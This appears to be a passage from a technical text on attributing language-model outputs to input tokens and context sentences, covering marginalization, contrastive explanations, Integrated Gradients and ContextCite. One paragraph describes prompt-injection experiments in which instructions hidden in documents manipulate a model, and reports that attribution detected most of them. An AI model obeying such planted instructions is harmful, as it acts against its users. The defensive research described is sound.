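maximise:  Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H( f(· | x̃) )

Here x is a complete example with the correct answer y, x̃ is a shortened one, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. H is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. Accuracy on complete examples changed by less than one percentage point. The shortest texts that preserved an answer became longer, but they still averaged five words or fewer. These networks predate today's large language models, so the figures show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens now.

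### Averaging over words that could fill the gap

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, brought conditional removal to text. BERT estimates which words could stand in the gap, and the method averages the classifier's probability over them:

p(c | x without word i) = Σ_w p(c | x with w in place of word i) · p(w | the other words)

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skip candidate tokens with a likelihood below 0.00001. A word's score is its weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds of the class, c.

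Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma scores 2.5 bits, which is high for a comma. Replacing it with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there. If all the other candidates left the probability unchanged, the comma would score 0.07 bits under the averaging rule.

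They compared the two rules on film reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of each word. Neutral words had a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding tokens. On average, 72% of a sentence's positive words were among its ten highest-scoring tokens with averaging, and 64% with padding. These labels are only indirect evidence about the classifiers.

Averaging also changes what a score means. In a sentence that called something "a bit disappointing", "bit" counted against the class "negative" because stronger words such as "very" could have replaced it. Replacing "bit" with a padding token did not show this effect, because that method does not compare the word with its alternatives.

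When a word is replaced, its score depends on how predictable it is. For "The acting is not bad", suppose that only "not" and "really" fit the gap, with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.6, and that "The acting is really bad" has a 0.02 probability of being positive. The average probability is 0.4 · 0.70 + 0.6 · 0.02 = 0.292. As a difference in probability, "not" scores 0.41, compared with 0.65 under deletion. If the rest of a longer review raised the likelihood of "not" to 0.9, the score would fall to 0.07, even if the classifier's probabilities for the two versions stayed the same.

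### A test with brackets

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) built a test with a known answer. They trained a small network to tell well-formed strings of round and square brackets from strings with one wrong bracket, until it made no mistakes. A network can do this perfectly only by matching each opening bracket with its closing one, so a good method should find the strongest interactions (the joint effects of two parts) between matching brackets.

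They then repeated the test on English sentences with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they used to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Here the expected interactions were the links between words in an automatic grammatical analysis. The table shows how highly an interaction version of the Shapley value ranked the expected pairs, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is random:

| What stands in for absent parts | Brackets | English sentences |
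|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Padding token | not tested | 0.668 |
| Symbols or words drawn independently | 0.876 | 0.714 |
| Symbols or words drawn jointly | 0.923 | 0.696 |
| Symbols drawn to fit those still present | 0.989 | not tested |
| Each bracket swapped for the other type | 1.000 | not tested |

Zero embeddings gave the worst result for brackets and the best for English. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a zero embedding happens to be fairly neutral in RoBERTa, but this gives no reason to expect the same in other models. Swapping brackets worked perfectly because it preserves the structure of the string, but English has no equivalent swap.

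The summary matters too. When each pair of English words was scored by the effect of removing both at once, padding tokens did better than zeros (0.757 against 0.702), and the result for independently drawn words dropped to 0.518, about chance. Random words tend to make a sentence ungrammatical whichever pair they replace, which may be why they do so badly with a model that judges grammar. The English results are weaker evidence than the bracket results, because RoBERTa need not follow the links of a grammatical analysis.

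### Training the model on gaps

Kim and colleagues did not test the mask token because their classifiers had not been trained to classify text containing it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes avoiding this problem by training the model on inputs altered by the removal rule, so that the inputs an attribution method creates resemble the training data. As with training on photographs that have blacked-out patches, this produces a different model, so it suits developers who choose the removal rule before they train.

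*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea from the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a masked-diffusion language model. The training program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1, replaces tokens with the mask token at that rate, and has the model predict the originals. The model thereby learns that the mask token means "no information at this position". To explain an output, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask token's embedding as the baseline.

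Left-to-right language models usually learn only to predict the next token from the complete text before it. They are not trained to represent a missing token, so a zero embedding or a padding token in the middle of a prompt is off-distribution.

If masked training worked perfectly, masking a word would be a form of conditional removal. The best possible prediction from a text with a gap is the average of the predictions with each possible word filled in, weighted by how likely that word is given the visible words. This average is the sum in Kim and colleagues' formula, with the model's own prediction in place of the classifier's, and the model would compute it in a single run.

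The inputs along the Integrated Gradients path are less like the model's training inputs than the baseline is. During training, each position holds either the mask token or a real token, whereas a point halfway along the path mixes their embeddings. Training never produces such mixtures, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states the model was trained on. Replacing whole tokens with the mask token would avoid the mixtures. The four interpretability metrics they define all concern the model's internal concepts, so the argument for the mask baseline depends on how the model was built, not on a test of the token scores.

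### Replacing a prompt token without a mask

A left-to-right model can also average over possible words, without a mask token and without help from BERT. It does not directly provide the probability of a word given the text that follows, but Shilpika and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. The weight of a candidate w for a position in the prompt is:

B(w) ∝ P(w | earlier tokens) · P(later tokens | earlier tokens and w)

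The weights add up to one over the vocabulary. The score compares the probability of a fixed reply under the actual prompt with its average probability over the candidates:

A = log [ P(reply | prompt) / Σ_w B(w) · P(reply | prompt with w) ]

Averaging over the words that could fill a token's position keeps the prompt's length and removes only the information about which token stood there. Suppose a prompt contains "The acting is not bad", and the model replies "Recommended" with a probability of 0.70. With "really" in place of "not", that probability would be 0.02. After "The acting is", the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "not" and 0.05 to "really". The probability that "bad" comes next is 0.02 after "not" and 0.06 after "really". Multiplying gives 0.002 for "not bad" and 0.003 for "really bad", so if no other word fits, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average probability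 of the reply is 0.292, and "not" scores ln(0.70/0.292), or 0.87.

A negative score, like that of "age" in "Passage", means that the likely alternatives would make the reply more probable. A score near zero can mean either that the rest of the prompt makes the token predictable or that the reply doesn't depend on it. Shilpika and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy of the weights B(w), which is low for a predictable token and high when many candidates fit. In one prompt about a police officer searching a room, "police" scored close to zero in Llama 3.2 1B, even though the model gave "customs" and "security" higher probabilities in that position. The reply was about examining a doorknob, which any of these officers could do.

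Tokens with scores near zero often had high entropy in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but rarely in newer models. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign that the older models had learned the distribution of their training text less well. The evidence comes from seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters each. The method would take a lot of computation for long prompts, because it sums over the whole vocabulary at every position.

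### Six removal rules for questions about photographs

A vision-language model receives both an image and a text, so the removal rule has to cover both. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six rules on Qwen3-VL-4B, using 100 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. The input parts were the tokens of the question and groups of neighbouring image patches. The instructions and formatting around the question stayed in place.

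They used KernelSHAP to explain how close the model's answer is to the one it gives from the text alone. They then combined the scores for each question into a single number, the language prior bias, which is lower when the image moves the answer away from the text-only answer:

| Removal rule | Mismatch with no image | Average bias | Bias, right answers | Bias, wrong answers | Rank correlation with blocked attention |
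|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | −0.330 | −0.411 | +0.181 | – |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 | −0.439 | −0.467 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.608 | −0.662 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.651 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.516 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 | −0.422 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

The mismatch column shows how closely each rule matches removing the image. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues hid every image token and compared the model's answer probabilities with those it gives when it receives no image. The column reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. Blocked attention came closest to the no-image probabilities by a wide margin, while a black or grey picture still gives the model a picture to respond to. The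 comparison somewhat favours blocked attention, because blocking every image token is nearly the same operation as leaving the image out.

The other five rules ranked the questions by bias in almost the same order as blocked attention did. But the bias is one summary number per question, so the scores of individual words and image regions could still differ. The average bias of wrong answers was also +0.181 with blocked attention but −0.154 with average embeddings, so the same mistakes appear to depend more on the text under the first rule and more on the image under the second.

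Small differences between the averages deserve little weight, because the columns are slightly inconsistent. The removal rule does not affect whether an answer is right, so the share of wrong answers should be the same in every row, but the averages imply about 6% in the padding row and about 19% in the grey row.

The table is also less informative about words than about images. The black, grey and blurred rules differ only in how they hide the image, and all three block attention to absent words. Only three of the six rules therefore hide text in different ways, and none deletes words or samples replacements.

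## A generated word explained by its prompt

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one and appends it to the text that the model reads at the next step. Each generated token is therefore first an output and then an input. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer y₁, …, y_T is a product of T predictions:

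p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats each token prediction as a separate classification. In its example, the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" has eight tokens, and the most likely first token of the answer is "No", with a probability of about 36%. One can compute Shapley values for "No", append it to the prompt, and then explain the next token while keeping "No" fixed. A six-token answer therefore gets 48 scores, eight for each token. Reducing them to one list requires deciding which part of the answer to explain and whether the model's earlier tokens should also receive scores.

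### One word instead of another

Explaining even a single token is harder than explaining a class, because each choice of token settles several things at once, such as grammar and meaning. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit it equally well.

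They therefore explain why the model preferred a target word t to a chosen alternative f, which they call the foil:

explained output = q(t | x) − q(f | x)

Here q is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. With logits, anything that raises both words' scores equally cancels out, as in the comparison of two image classes. The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

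Grammatical agreement shows the effect clearly. "Many teenagers were helping" can continue with "themselves" but not with "herself". Suppose the logits are as follows, with a zero embedding in place of each removed word (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Logit of "themselves" | Logit of "herself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Without "helping" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Without "teenagers" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

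If the explained output is the logit of "themselves", "helping" scores 3 and "teenagers" scores 2. If it is the difference in logits, "helping" scores 0 and "teenagers" scores 3, because the verb makes a pronoun of this kind likely but only the noun determines which one.

Yin and Neubig tested this on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. For 12 types of pair, they wrote rules to find the word that determines which version is correct. They averaged 1/rank for that word, so a value of 1 means it always had the highest score. The table gives three results for GPT-2. Gradient × input multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient, and erasure is the method in the example above.

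| Choice | Average distance to the deciding word | Random scores | Gradient × input: target only | Gradient × input: target minus foil | Erasure: target only | Erasure: target minus foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers … themselves/herself" | 2.9 | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| "those lucky guys/guy" | 2.1 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| "this mouse/mice" | 1.0 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.352 |

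Contrastive explanations did better than ordinary ones on average over all 12 types, and for most methods contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the choice. They did worse for "this mouse", where the deciding word comes immediately before the choice. Ordinary explanations tend to highlight that position anyway, so their success there may have little to do with grammar.

Ten graduate students in machine learning also used the explanations to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, making 4,000 guesses in total. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Contrast raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with gradient × input and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure, a gain at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy stayed between 47% and 52%, about chance, with or without an explanation. Contrast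 had a larger effect on opinions, raising the share of erasure explanations that students called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%.

A user must still choose the foil from tens of thousands of tokens, but many foils lead to similar explanations, so in practice the choice is often between kinds of foil. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the scores each foil produced. For the target "black", one group consisted mainly of other colours and another of nationalities and places.

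### The model's own words as input parts

In translation, the right word can depend on what the model has already written. Yin and Neubig give the example "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today". In French, "it" must become "il" or "elle", depending on the gender of the noun. The contrastive explanation for "il" credits "nouveau vase" in the partial French translation, because these words show that the noun is masculine.

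A mistake in one generated word can also contribute to a mistake in a later one. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "his job". For the wrong pronoun, "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while the model's own "leraar" (a male teacher) scored 0.13. This suggests that the masculine noun contributed to the masculine pronoun. The English "her" scored higher still, at 0.21, but these scores measure the size of an effect and not its direction, so "her" may have counted against "zijn". For translation models of this type, the Inseq software library lets the user include the partial translation in the attribution or leave it out.

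Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already generated. The method divides each prediction into shares that add up to one. In English-to-French translation, the share of the English sentence shrank as the translation grew. It also dropped sharply when they replaced the start of the translation with unrelated French text, even a single token. A high share for the model's own words can therefore be a sign that the translation is departing from its source.

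### Three questions about "noir"

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies such choices. His example is the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, which a model answers with "Le chien est noir." At least three questions are possible:

| Question | Explained output | Parts that receive scores | Earlier output |
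|---|---|---|---|
| What made "noir" likely as the next token? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Scored |
| Which prompt words made "noir" likely after "Le chien est"? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt | Fixed |
| Which prompt words made the whole answer likely? | Sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens | Prompt | Fixed |

With the same model and method, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the first question and to "black" under the second. Nguyen calls a full statement of the question an "attribution contract". It specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates the output, and the parts that can receive scores.

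Fixed tokens stay in the text with their real embeddings, and the attribution method moves only the other tokens to the baseline. This can change the order of the prompt words, as a small invented model shows. Let b stand for "black", t for "French" and c for the earlier output, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the explained output be 4·b·c + 3·t. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros then gives:

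| Earlier output | Score of "black" | Score of "French" | Score of "Le chien est" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Fixed | 4 | 3 | – | 7 |

"Black" shares the credit for the first term with the earlier output unless that output is fixed. This is why "Black" ranks below "French" in the first row and above it in the second.

Treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second is what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy." Suppose a model adds a false fact to a summary, and the scores for the false word fall mainly on the words just before it. These scores show only what made the word likely as the next token, but a developer might conclude from them that the source document had nothing to do with the error and adjust how the model generates text. If the earlier part of the summary were held fixed, the scores might be highest for a misleading sentence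 in the document.

Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence in stages and have no fixed next token, which raises further questions. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one could ask which stage determined "Paris". The stages would then be the input parts, and an experimenter would disturb one at a time and measure the effect on the final answer.

To find out how much these choices matter, Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that generates text from left to right, to answer 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. He explained the logit of each generated token with Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero embeddings. When all tokens could receive scores, the absolute scores fell on these parts of the text:

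| Part of the text | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

Much of the formatting share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which often attracts attention in language models without carrying content. The model's own earlier words received a slightly larger share than the question. Their share probably depends on the length of the answer, since the first token of an answer has no earlier output to draw on. Voita and colleagues saw the influence of earlier output grow during a translation.

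Nguyen then fixed the earlier output and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. Their rank correlation was 0.63, and the overlap between their five highest-ranked tokens was 0.56. Removing the model's own words from a finished list of scores would instead leave the order of the prompt tokens unchanged.

### Influence that passes through earlier output

Fixing the earlier output can hide the influence of prompt text that affects a later word through that output. Suppose a prompt consists of the sentences "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 apples" and "She buys 5 more", and the model writes "She starts with 12. The total is 17." Once "She starts with 12" is fixed, the model can reach 17 almost without the first sentence of the prompt, so that sentence would get a score near zero, although the calculation depends on it.

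Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. They first score all earlier sentences, including the model's own, for each sentence that the model generates. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. Each generated sentence g then passes its share on to the prompt:

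total share of prompt sentence i = direct share of i + Σ_g (share of g) · (total share of i in g)

In the apple example, suppose the answer "17" depends 40% on the second prompt sentence and 60% on "She starts with 12", which itself depends 90% on the first prompt sentence and 10% on the second. The first prompt sentence then gets an attribution of 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.54, and the second gets 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.46.

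Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share was within 50% of an equal split among the relevant sentences. CAGE increased coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of a model and an attribution method. With a method that replaces one sentence at a time, coverage for Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.230 to 0.425. With Integrated Gradients on the same model, it stayed almost the same (0.582 and 0.580). Coverage is higher when scores are spread evenly, which tracing several paths may cause by itself, but CAGE also improved the results of every deletion test they report. CAGE can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely, because it discards negative scores.

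Explaining the whole answer is another way to include more of the prompt's influence, since the total covers its effect on every token, but effects on different tokens can cancel. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain why a model continued a description of Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, with the interests "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores add up to −0.07, so the total would make the city look almost irrelevant to the three interests.

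When a user gives Captum an answer to explain, it explains this sum over tokens by default, and the user chooses which parts of the prompt receive scores. Nguyen classifies Captum among tools that typically explain the next token and include the model's earlier output. Users can evidently answer more than one of his questions with Captum, so naming the software is not enough to specify an explanation.

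### Logit, log-probability and probability of one token

The choice between a logit and a probability, familiar from classifiers, also affects the ranking of prompt tokens. Nguyen explained the same generated tokens on three scales and compared the results:

| Explained outputs | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
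| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Switching between the logit and the log-probability therefore reorders the prompt tokens at least as much as fixing the earlier output does. As with image classes, the gradients differ because the logit includes any effect that a prompt word has on all the logits equally, while the log-probability leaves it out.

The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a factor, the probability itself, but this factor changes along the path of Integrated Gradients. Suppose that only word A has an effect in the first half of the path, where the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and only word B has an effect in the second half, where it rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

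| Explained output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Probability | 0.099 | 0.8 |

A multiplies the probability by 100 and B by only 9, so A ranks first for the log-probability, but B ranks first for the probability itself because it adds far more to it. Part of the measured disagreement could also be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients is hard to compute accurately for this model.

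### Experts that change along the path

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. As Integrated Gradients moves the input from the baseline to the real text, the router can switch to different experts. The output then jumps, a change that gradients don't capture.

For example, let f(x) = x for x below 0.5 and f(x) = x + 1 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1. The completeness residual is the share of the total change missing from the score, here 50%.

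Nguyen measured the residual on 60 questions in two ways. In one, the router chose the experts again at every step of the path. In the other, he fixed the experts the router had chosen for the real text but let their weights vary. With the choice recomputed, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. A residual above 100% means that the estimate missed by more than the whole change. With the choice fixed, the median residual fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. At 200 steps, the residual was lower with the choice fixed than with it recomputed for 57 of the 60 questions.

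Switching experts therefore causes most of the error. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave large, unstable residuals when the router reselected experts at each step. With the experts fixed, however, the scores explain a slightly different model, one that would use the same experts even for an empty prompt. The real model would probably use others for that prompt.

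Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model from the previous section, has no such switches on the path, because Nguyen replays the order in which it filled in the tokens. Its residual generally fell with more steps, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the test with fixed experts.

The rankings were still useful even when the residual was large. Nguyen removed tokens from OLMoE's input in order of their scores and compared the effect with random orders. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The size of this advantage correlated only weakly with the residual (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). A method can miss much of the total change in the output and still place the most important tokens near the top. However, a random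 order is a low standard, and beating it does not show that the individual scores are accurate.

All of these experiments use Integrated Gradients, short factual answers and a few models. They show that the choices can matter a lot, but the 29% share and the correlations may be quite different for a long report or another attribution method.

### Explaining the whole distribution

Sometimes no single next token is worth explaining, because several would do equally well. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers three outputs to explain with the same gradient method: the logit of one token, the whole probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the model's confidence, measured by the length of its final hidden vector.

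To explain the whole distribution, a gradient method cannot use the distance from the original distribution as its output. This distance is at its minimum, zero, at the real input, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues instead find the direction in which moving the final hidden vector changes the distribution most, and score each input token by how strongly it can move the vector in that direction. This takes a single backward pass through the model.

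The tests used six small language models, with English passages and German-to-English translation. Each test replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Explaining the distribution or the confidence gave significantly better results than the best established method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is surprising because neither the distribution nor the confidence refers to the correct token.

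Many of the gains were small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the English passages, the test score was 1.32 for both new outputs, 1.28 for the best established method and 0.26 for random removal. Integrated Gradients was clearly best in one combination, Gemma-3 4B on translation. The attribution scores also have no sign, so they can identify influential words but can't show whether a word favours or counts against a particular continuation.

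Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain one token but combine three measurements:

score of token i = M_i · (0.5 · S_i + 0.5 · I_i)

M_i estimates how much information flows from token i to the prediction through the model's attention layers. S_i measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, which can reveal an effect where the gradient is zero. I_i is the change in the whole next-token distribution when token i is masked. The product is never negative and does not divide a single output among the tokens, so completeness does not apply to it.

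To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. Their measure is the share of attribution on the relevant science words minus the share on the story. For GPT-J, they report 4.80 for HETA, −0.34 for Integrated Gradients and −0.12 for ContextCite, a method for tracing answers to their context. But they define the shares to add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1. The published numbers must be on some other scale, so the size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret. HETA also takes more time and memory than simpler methods and becomes less efficient on long texts.

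## A long answer traced to passages in its context

Users often give a language model a question along with a document, the context. A reader of the answer may want to know which passages it came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives each sentence of the context one score for the whole answer, or for one statement in it. Scoring every prompt token for every answer token would be of little help, because a 2,000-token article and a 100-token answer would produce 200,000 scores.

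Their method is a variant of LIME in which the input parts are sentences and the removal rule is deletion. The model first answers the question Q with the full context, which gives the response R. The program then draws random on/off vectors v that keep each sentence with a probability of one half. It deletes the other sentences and computes how likely the model would be to write exactly R from what remains:

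f(v) = p(R | remaining context, Q)

This step generates no new text. The model reads R after the shortened context, and the program multiplies the probabilities of R's tokens. The explained output is the log-odds of this probability, to which the program fits a linear function:

minimise over b, w₁, …, w_d:  Σ_v [ log( f(v)/(1 − f(v)) ) − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d v_d ]² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The coefficients wᵢ are the scores. All vectors have equal weight, whereas LIME gives more weight to those close to the original input. The penalty at the end, known as the LASSO, sets most coefficients to exactly zero. To explain a single statement, the program replaces f with the probability of that statement given the remaining context, the question and the response so far.

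### Why the fit uses log-odds and few sentences

Suppose an answer draws on two sentences, A and B, with these invented values:

| Sentences kept | Log-odds of the answer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.002 |
| Only A | −1 | 0.27 |
| Only B | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 3 | 0.95 |

Sentence A adds 5 to the log-odds whether or not B is present, so a linear function fits the log-odds column exactly. A adds 0.27 to the probability without B and 0.83 with it, so no linear function fits the probabilities exactly. A linear function fitted to probabilities can also predict values below 0 or above 1. The exact wording of a long answer usually has a tiny probability, which makes its log-odds almost equal to its log-probability. It therefore hardly matters here which of those two is used, as long as it isn't the probability itself.

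Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the fit with a question about the weather in Antarctica, which Llama-3-8B answered from a context of 98 sentences. They fitted the coefficients using only 32 shortened contexts. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations, but a sparse fit can work if few sentences matter. In this case two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. When sentences were deleted at random, the log-odds fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting those two sentences. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

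In theory, the number of shortened contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. By contrast, deleting sentences one at a time takes one run of the model per sentence, or 166 runs for the average context in TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

The main tests covered two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and a collection of news articles to summarise. One test measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. In another, random sentences were deleted to check whether the scores of the remaining ones predicted the ranking of the resulting probabilities. With 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on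 attention, gradients, text similarity and single deletions. Attention-based scores came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Scoring individual words gave less accurate predictions than scoring sentences, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences and words interact more strongly.

### Passages that cause an answer and passages that support it

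A passage can cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and states something false. A passage may also fully support a statement that the model would have made anyway from what it learned in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for causes "contributive" attribution and the search for support "corroborative" attribution. Their method looks for causes, while citations that a model writes into its own answer are normally meant to show support.

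The cause of an answer is what matters when someone has hidden an instruction in a web page to manipulate the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in documents and checked whether the planted sentence received the highest score. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85% in two sets of about 20 attacks each. In one of the misses, the model refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence about the protester was probably the real cause.

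In another example, the context supported the answer, but no sentence in it had a measurable effect. Asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B correctly named the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence in the article about him was 0.04, compared with 34 for the top sentence behind a statement in a news summary. The model may have been able to answer without the article, or the article may have mentioned the party so often that some mention survived every random deletion.

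The two kinds of attribution can be used together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. This check predicted which answers were correct better than the same check against the whole context.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. The score for the sentence about Charlie then includes the effect of a new, false claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

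### Rescoring the answer or generating a new one

ContextCite needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which many commercial services do not return. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduce a framework called MExGen that also works when the model returns only text. It uses a scalarizer, a function that turns text into one number that can be explained:

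| Scalarizer | What the number measures | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | How likely the original answer still is, per token | Token probabilities |
| Embedding similarity | The cosine similarity of two vectors, one for each answer | Text |
| BERTScore | How well the words of the two answers match in meaning | Text |
| BARTScore | How likely a second language model is to write the original answer when given the new one | Text |
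| Entailment log-odds | Whether the new answer follows from the original, according to a model trained to judge this | Text |

For an original answer with T tokens, the first scalarizer is:

S = (1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | altered prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Like ContextCite, this scalarizer rescores the original answer. Dividing by T makes answers of different lengths comparable and doesn't change the ranking of the passages for any one answer. For the other four scalarizers, the model writes a new answer from the altered prompt, and the program compares that answer with the original.

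Rescoring measures how likely the model is to write the same words after a passage is removed, while regeneration shows what it would write instead. Their results can differ whether or not the stated fact changes. Suppose the original answer is "The trial starts on Tuesday" and the model, without one of the passages, writes "The trial starts on Thursday". Only one word has changed, so a similarity score may stay high even though the probability of the original answer has dropped sharply. If the model instead writes "It begins on Tuesday", the fact is the same, but the probability of the original wording may still have fallen.

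Regeneration can also miss a partial effect. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.6, a program that always picks the most likely token returns the same answer, and the passage scores zero. Sampling several answers would reveal the change but would require more runs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that different scalarizers produce. Embedding similarity and BERTScore gave very similar rankings, as did BARTScore and a variant based on a summarisation model. Between the two pairs, BERTScore and the summarisation variant had a rank correlation of 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for question answering. Average log-probability clearly differed from the rest, and BERTScore came closest to it. Explanations based on log-probability also did well in removal tests that measured the effect with other scalarizers, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues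 recommend log-probability wherever the probabilities are available.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company, significantly more participants thought that BERTScore, rather than log-probability, better explained how the model had produced a summary. They also preferred BERTScore. But participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighted passages, so they could judge whether a passage resembled or supported the summary but had no direct way to see whether it had caused the model to produce that summary.

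### From sentences to phrases and words

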